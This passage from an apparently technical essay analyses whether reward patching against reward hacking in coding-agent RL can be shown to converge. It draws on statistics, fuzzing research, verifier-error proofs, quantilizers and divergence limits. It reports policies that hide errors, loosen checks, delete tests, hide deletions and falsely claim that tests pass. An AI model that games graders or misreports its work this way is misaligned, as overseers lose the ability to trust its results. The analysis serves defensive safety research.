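where λ keeps the total advantage of the passing rollouts the same. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass, each with an advantage of +0.75. If two careful patches have a factor of 1 and two careless ones have 0.5, λ is about 1.33. The careful patches get +1.0 and the careless ones get +0.5. Training still reinforces careless work that passes the tests, but only half as strongly. (In practice, Xiaomi also limits how large λ can be.)

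The developers tested this comparison method by training the smaller model on coding tasks with and without it. Without it, the number of turns and the length of rollouts grew quickly, and more attempts hit the length limit. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and the pass rate kept improving through step 52.

Separate audits from a maintainer's point of view found that the ungraded policies had increasingly adopted habits that could help a patch pass but made the code worse. These policies hid errors, loosened checks on input, added code for situations that might never arise and changed settings just for the evaluation. The graded policies tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. Xiaomi gives no counts for these habits, so the size of the difference is unclear.

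Rewarding quality didn't lower the pass rate, even though the habits seem to trade quality for test results. One possible explanation is that the comparison also kept rollouts from growing too long, which helped the score enough to offset any loss. The trial changed quality and length at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

This grading still depends on which qualities somebody chose to list. In the date-parsing example, it should favor the narrow fix over the patch that also reformats a file and changes a team setting. But the five qualities don't include the accuracy of the agent's closing report, so a false claim that all tests pass could go unpenalized.

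Xiaomi faced a similar problem when it chose the software that gives the policy its tools and instructions during training. Commercial coding products include many instructions, and the reward doesn't measure whether the policy follows them. The developers expected a policy trained with these products to learn to ignore those instructions, so they used simpler versions without them. This avoids teaching the policy to ignore the instructions, but it also gives the policy no practice in following them.

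## Whether reward patching can be shown to have converged

Reward patching has converged when no important gaps remain in the reward. Developers usually stop on weaker evidence, such as an attacker that finds no new exploits or a reader who sees no more hacks. Whether that evidence is enough depends on which of four claims the developer wants to make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No gap was found | A record of who searched, with what access and for how long |
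| Gaps are rare under today's policy | Many independent rollouts from that policy, and a reliable way to recognize a gap |
| Gaps will stay rare during training | A limit on how far the policy can change, or independent checks throughout the run |
| No gap exists | A proof that covers every policy training could produce |

A developer can have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the next. Before MiMo-V2.6's training began, Xiaomi's hack agent could no longer exploit any environment, but the policies still produced confirmed hacks during the run. Testing can support a claim about the current policy, but a test before training isn't enough to support a claim about the rest of the run. For almost any realistic reward, it isn't possible to prove that no gap exists.

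### How many clean trials are enough

A behavior that appears in a fraction p of rollouts has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of being missing from n independent ones. After a clean result, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

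Each step of MiMo-V2.6's training used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 rollouts. A behavior that never appeared in 3,000 trials could still have a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 25 appearances in a single step. To bring that bound below one expected appearance per step, Xiaomi would need about 75,000 trials without the behavior, or three steps' worth of rollouts. Bringing it below one expected appearance across 30 steps would take about 2.3 million trials, three times as many rollouts as the training itself used.

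For very small samples, the exact 95% upper bound on the attack success rate after n straight failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The hacker-fixer loop stops after three failed attacks, which rules out only success rates above 63%. An attacker that succeeds 30% of the time would fail three times in a row in about a third of rounds, and each new round is another in which the loop could stop by luck.

The trials must also be independent, but rollouts on the same prompt are not. With 16 rollouts per prompt, 3,000 rollouts cover about 188 environments. If a gap is a fault in the environment, the sample size is 188, and up to 1.6% of environments could have the fault. That would be about 25 environments per step, or about 400 hacks if the policy learned to exploit them every time. Testing more environments with fewer rollouts each gives a better bound for the same compute.

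Finally, the developer must recognize the behavior when it appears. If a detector catches only a fraction s of cases, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles the bound. If the detector misses every case, there is no bound.

### Estimating the kinds of gap not yet seen

Patching usually uncovers many kinds of gap, and a developer may want to know how likely the next rollout is to reveal a new one. The Good-Turing estimate is

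chance of an unseen kind ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of rollouts and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why, set aside one of the n rollouts at random. Its kind is missing from the others only if that kind appeared once, which has a probability of f₁/n. The next rollout is in almost the same position as the one set aside. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

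For example, if 10 kinds of odd behavior each appear exactly once in a sample of 5,000 rollouts, the estimated chance that the next rollout shows a new kind is 0.2%. A step of 25,088 rollouts would then contain about 50 rollouts with behavior nobody had seen.

The guarantee behind this estimate is much looser than the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a version that holds for any fixed distribution of kinds. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

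1/n + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / n)

For 25,088 samples, this is about 3.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million samples.

A developer may also be unable to judge how serious a kind is when it has appeared only once or twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea from situations that have never appeared to situations with too few examples to rely on. A developer could use it to estimate how much of a run will take place in kinds of environment that auditors have barely examined.

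### What software testers do

Software testers face the same problem when they use fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asks what assurance such a search provides if it finds no bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) answers this by treating each new path through the program as a new species in an ecological survey. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week without causing a crash. The table gives the figures from the first day.

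| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

A crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is no higher than the chance that it takes a new path.

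The last row uses a related formula that estimates the number of undiscovered paths as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. At 24 hours, this implied a total of about 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. Because the formula gives a lower bound on the total, it can make a search look more complete than it is, so it is a risky basis for declaring a search finished.

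Software reliability growth curves use the number of faults found over time instead. A common one is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where m(t) is the number of faults found by time t, a is the total number and b is the speed of discovery. If three equal rounds of attacks find 40, 20 and 10 exploits, the curve predicts a total of 80, with 10 still to find. This assumes that the total is fixed, that every round searches in the same way, and that repairs add no new faults. Reward patching can break all three assumptions.

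### When the search adapts

Many fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, which makes discovery harder to predict. Ten minutes into the image-library test, 70.5% of the program's statements had run. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but coverage reached 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were close. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) addresses the same difficulty for testers who want to stop once discoveries fall below a certain rate, such as 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes.

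Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that ordinary estimates substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer is adaptive, because its chance of finding a particular error increases as it learns. An engineer might need to continue the search orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high when a single sample produces several discoveries. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test enters a new part of a program and covers about a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that cover at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. On real programs, the median error of their method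 was a fifth of Good-Turing's. The same correction suits a coding agent, because a single rollout might delete a test, hide the deletion and change a team setting.

Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem than fuzzing, because each update makes rewarded behavior more common. Suppose training raises the odds of a hack by 20% per step. A hack that starts at 1 in 100,000 rollouts would reach half of all rollouts after about 63 steps. Ruling out that starting rate takes 300,000 trials without the hack. Ten times as many trials would rule out a rate of 1 in a million, but a hack just below that rate would reach half of all rollouts only about 13 steps later. Real growth is less regular, but the number of trials required still grows much faster than the number of steps before the hack becomes common.

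### Gaps that the training record can't reveal

All these estimates also depend on sorting results into kinds. A fuzzer's tools record which path each input takes and whether the program crashes. Some qualities that people want from a coding agent have no comparable tool. If nobody has thought to separate accurate closing reports from false ones, both count as the same familiar kind. The estimated chance of finding a new kind could then be zero even if every report were false.

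*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for graders that accept some wrong answers. It compares two cases with the same tasks, starting policy and grader. Every answer the grader accepts is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so both cases produce the same training records with the same probabilities. A monitor that relies only on those records, however detailed, must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

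The proof shows that convergence can't be inferred from a smooth reward curve or any other statistic that depends only on the grader's verdicts, but it doesn't count against auditing rollouts. A person who reads the logs can still find wrong answers, because they know what a correct answer is.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right only at the end. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were fully correct. When the researchers checked whether each accepted answer was fully correct and used the results to adjust the updates, 97.2% were correct. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%.

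The formal guarantee holds only if the audits cover every wrong answer that the policy might produce and the grader would accept, throughout the period in question. The experiment shows that partial audits can work without meeting that condition, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

### Checking throughout a run

A developer who wants to claim that gaps will stay rare can keep checking during training with a better but more expensive grader. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two sets of coding tasks, starting from policies that already hacked in about a quarter of rollouts. On the LeetCode tasks, they rechecked about a third of the passing rollouts and penalized each hack they caught so that it scored lower than an honest failure. They began with the prompts that had the fewest passing rollouts, because a hack there receives the largest advantage.

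Hacking on these tasks fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers chose prompts in random order but kept the penalty and the share of checks the same, 36% to 52% of rollouts were still hacks at the end. Hacking also stayed high, at 40% to 45%, when they rechecked only a tenth of the passing rollouts.

A developer who examined one run at step 20 could have concluded that hacking was nearly solved and stopped too soon. With a tenth of passes checked and a much larger penalty, hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16–20, but it rose to 10.2% by steps 36–40 and reached 44.9% within the first ten steps of a continuation.

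Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps in their main runs and treated the better grader as reliable. They warn that training would push the policy toward any blind spots that grader had. Continued checking therefore requires a trustworthy source of judgments throughout training, and it covers only the qualities those judgments include.

### Unhackable rewards

To show that no gap exists, a developer would need a reward that training can't exploit however it changes the policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition. Let J₁(π) be policy π's average total reward under the proxy, and J₂(π) its average total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ for which

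J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable on that set.

The main theorem concerns sets that contain some policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it. If the true reward isn't constant on such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because a policy's average total reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If neither reward is constant on the set and the two rank its policies differently, some small change in behavior raises one sum and lowers the other.

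The cleaning robot in the paper shows why the set of policies matters. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, this proxy is unhackable. Gaining a proxy point means cleaning another scored room, which makes up for the loss of the kitchen. The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can clean a room some of the time:

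| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic 90% of the time, kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Attic always, kitchen never | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Language models also choose their outputs probabilistically, so the theorem's condition is a natural one for them. The result still holds for the set of policies with nearly the best possible score and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets allow small changes in every direction.

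If a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the developer usually can't write down. The finite case is more helpful after training, when a developer who must choose among 20 saved checkpoints can have people evaluate all 20 and see whether the proxy ever ranks a worse one above a better one. That check doesn't cover checkpoints produced by further training.

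The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a reward patch gives the kitchen a weight of 0.99 instead of 1. The proxy is still hackable, but no change that raises its value can lower the true reward by as much as 0.01. A patch can therefore make hacking almost harmless without making the reward unhackable. The theorem also assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It does not imply that a policy will find a harmful change.

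### Nearest unblocked strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, makes a different argument against convergence in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an AI's best option, X, is undesirable, and its designers add a penalty that covers X. The next-best option may be X′, a very similar option that just avoids the penalty. Each patch then leads to another slightly different version of the same behavior. Companies do something similar when they respond to a new law with a practice that barely complies.

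*Nearest unblocked strategy* lists three conditions for this to happen:

- The AI searches for whatever achieves its goal, so an option similar to the blocked one can serve the same purpose.
- The situation is too complicated for designers to list every similar option.
- The designers have no complete test of what they value.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because designers can check every square. Chess is too complicated to check that way, but it fails the third condition, because its rules define a win completely.

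Patching can end even when all three conditions hold. It has to continue only if the next option is also undesirable and scores better than honest work. Suppose three exploits earn 10, 9 and 8 points and an honest solution earns 7. After three patches, the honest solution scores highest. The argument that patching never ends is stronger when the policy keeps gaining new options, because a more capable policy might discover a fourth exploit worth 9. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect new gaps as capability grows, but it doesn't prove that every round of patching will fail.

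The experiments support this narrower conclusion. In Zeng and colleagues' work, the hacker moved from one exploit to another as repairs accumulated, and the Qwen team's agents found new routes to hidden fixes late in training. But some repairs, such as cutting off network access, close many similar routes at once. A patch to the reward can also shift the pressure to a different quality. In the earlier budget example, rewarding x and y still left nothing for z.

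*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses a possible way out, in which the AI learns the general rule behind a series of patches. But Yudkowsky argues that if human values are complicated, a set of labeled examples probably won't cover everything that "not this sort of thing" is meant to exclude. He instead favors listing the kinds of action that are allowed. Zeng and colleagues did this on a small scale by letting the grader receive only the files that the task should produce. However, such a list also rules out good solutions that nobody thought to include.

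### Claims with stated limits

Developers can still make useful claims short of full convergence. The simplest covers a specific attacker with a stated level of access and number of attempts. For example, suppose an attacker that can't read the grader makes three attempts on each of 1,000 randomly chosen environments and never succeeds. By the rule of three, the developer can say with 95% confidence that this attacker would succeed in at most 0.3% of similar environments. The attacker should not have been used during patching, because the patches will be fitted to the exploits it tends to find.

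Such a claim is honest and testable, but it applies only to the conditions it names. For example, the hardened KernelBench graders blocked Claude Opus 5 until the model could read them. The developer must repeat the tests whenever a stronger attacker becomes available, and should report how many honest solutions still pass.

Another approach is to restrict what the policy can do, for example by making test files read-only. This can rule out a particular harm, but it also prevents some legitimate work, such as correcting a faulty test. It doesn't make the reward unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because the policy can still vary its remaining actions.

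For some graders, a developer could prove that the code meets a formal specification. Unlike testing, a proof covers every possible input, but the specification itself can still have gaps. If the specification for a sorting task requires only that the output be in order, a verified grader will accept an empty list. For the date-parsing task, a proof might guarantee that accepted patches handle every date format on a list, but it would not cover reformatted files or the accuracy of the report.

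A proof about one part of a system also doesn't protect the rest. *STADS* gives the example of a hacker who stole $31 million on the Ethereum blockchain in July 2017 by exploiting the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

### Limiting unlisted harm with quantilizers

Some guarantees limit harm without requiring a list of possible harms. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a method with this kind of guarantee, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to maximizing a reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of maximizing with the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

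Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the method and tests it. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D, such as the rollouts of a trusted policy. It ranks them by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each rollout above the cutoff becomes 1/q times as likely, and those below it are never chosen. For every rollout a, the new probability therefore satisfies

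Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that rollout a does in ways the reward ignores, with c(a) never below zero. The average harm is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a)

If the base policy causes $1 of unlisted damage per 100 rollouts on average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most $10 on average over the same number. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the damage consists of. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit of n times the base policy's average damage, because the chosen rollout must be one of n ordinary samples.

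The limit on average harm depends on the base policy's own average harm. If one base rollout in a million causes a $1 billion disaster, the average harm is $1,000 per rollout, and picking from the top 10% could raise it to $10,000. The limit also holds only if the selection applies to whole rollouts, because an agent that picked from its top 10% at each of 20 actions could make a particular sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely.

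The guarantee also depends on the proxy's errors being mainly in one direction. Carey shows that it holds if the unscored part of a rollout can only be harmful, or if its benefits have a known maximum. If unscored harms and benefits are both unlimited, they may cancel out in the base policy, and selecting by the proxy could keep the harms while losing the benefits. In that case, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee.

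In Carey's experiments, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better on the true reward than agents that maximized the proxy in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer that used the top 1% did much better in a game about a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee didn't fully carry over to the trained agents because they only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

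### What regularized training guarantees

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a softer limit, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The usual measure is KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely a rollout is under the new policy than under the reference, averaged over the new policy's rollouts. The χ² divergence gives more weight to large increases in probability.

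These measures protect against rare behavior to very different degrees. A quantilizer that picks from the top 13.5% of base rollouts has a KL divergence of 2 from the base policy and a χ² divergence of 6.4. For each of these limits, the table gives the highest rate an unlisted behavior could reach if a developer imposed only that limit and the behavior appeared in one base rollout in a million.

| What the developer limits | Limit | Highest possible rate |
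|---|---|---|
| Increase in any rollout's probability | 7.4 times | 0.00074% |
| χ² divergence | 6.4 | 0.25% |
| KL divergence | 2 | 18% |

A KL limit can allow a very rare behavior to become common because it restricts only the average change. This matters most when a grader occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. If the grader overrates that output by a million points, the average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 while the true reward hardly changes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that KL penalties do not solve the problem of such extreme errors. A pass-or-fail grader avoids this danger because no mistake can earn more than one point.

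With χ² divergence, a developer can obtain a guarantee about the true reward itself. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan developed this approach in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). If r is the positive correlation between proxy and true reward among the base policy's rollouts, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

with both gains measured in standard deviations. The square root is the most that the uncorrelated part of the proxy could have contributed. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the same proxy gain guarantees nothing.

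To estimate the correlation, people have to judge each rollout in a sample as a whole, but they don't have to list their criteria. The sample may still miss rare disasters, and people may overlook faults such as a convincing false report. The χ² divergence is also hard to measure for long rollouts, because a few very unlikely rollouts can dominate it.

Moya and colleagues add that a penalty based only on the policy and the grader applies equally to correct answers and to wrong ones that the grader accepts. It can slow both, but it can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without also reducing correct ones. Any such limit also weakens if developers keep moving the reference policy, as DeepSeek-AI did. With a fixed reference, a useful skill that the base policy shows once in a million rollouts faces the same ceiling as an equally rare hack.
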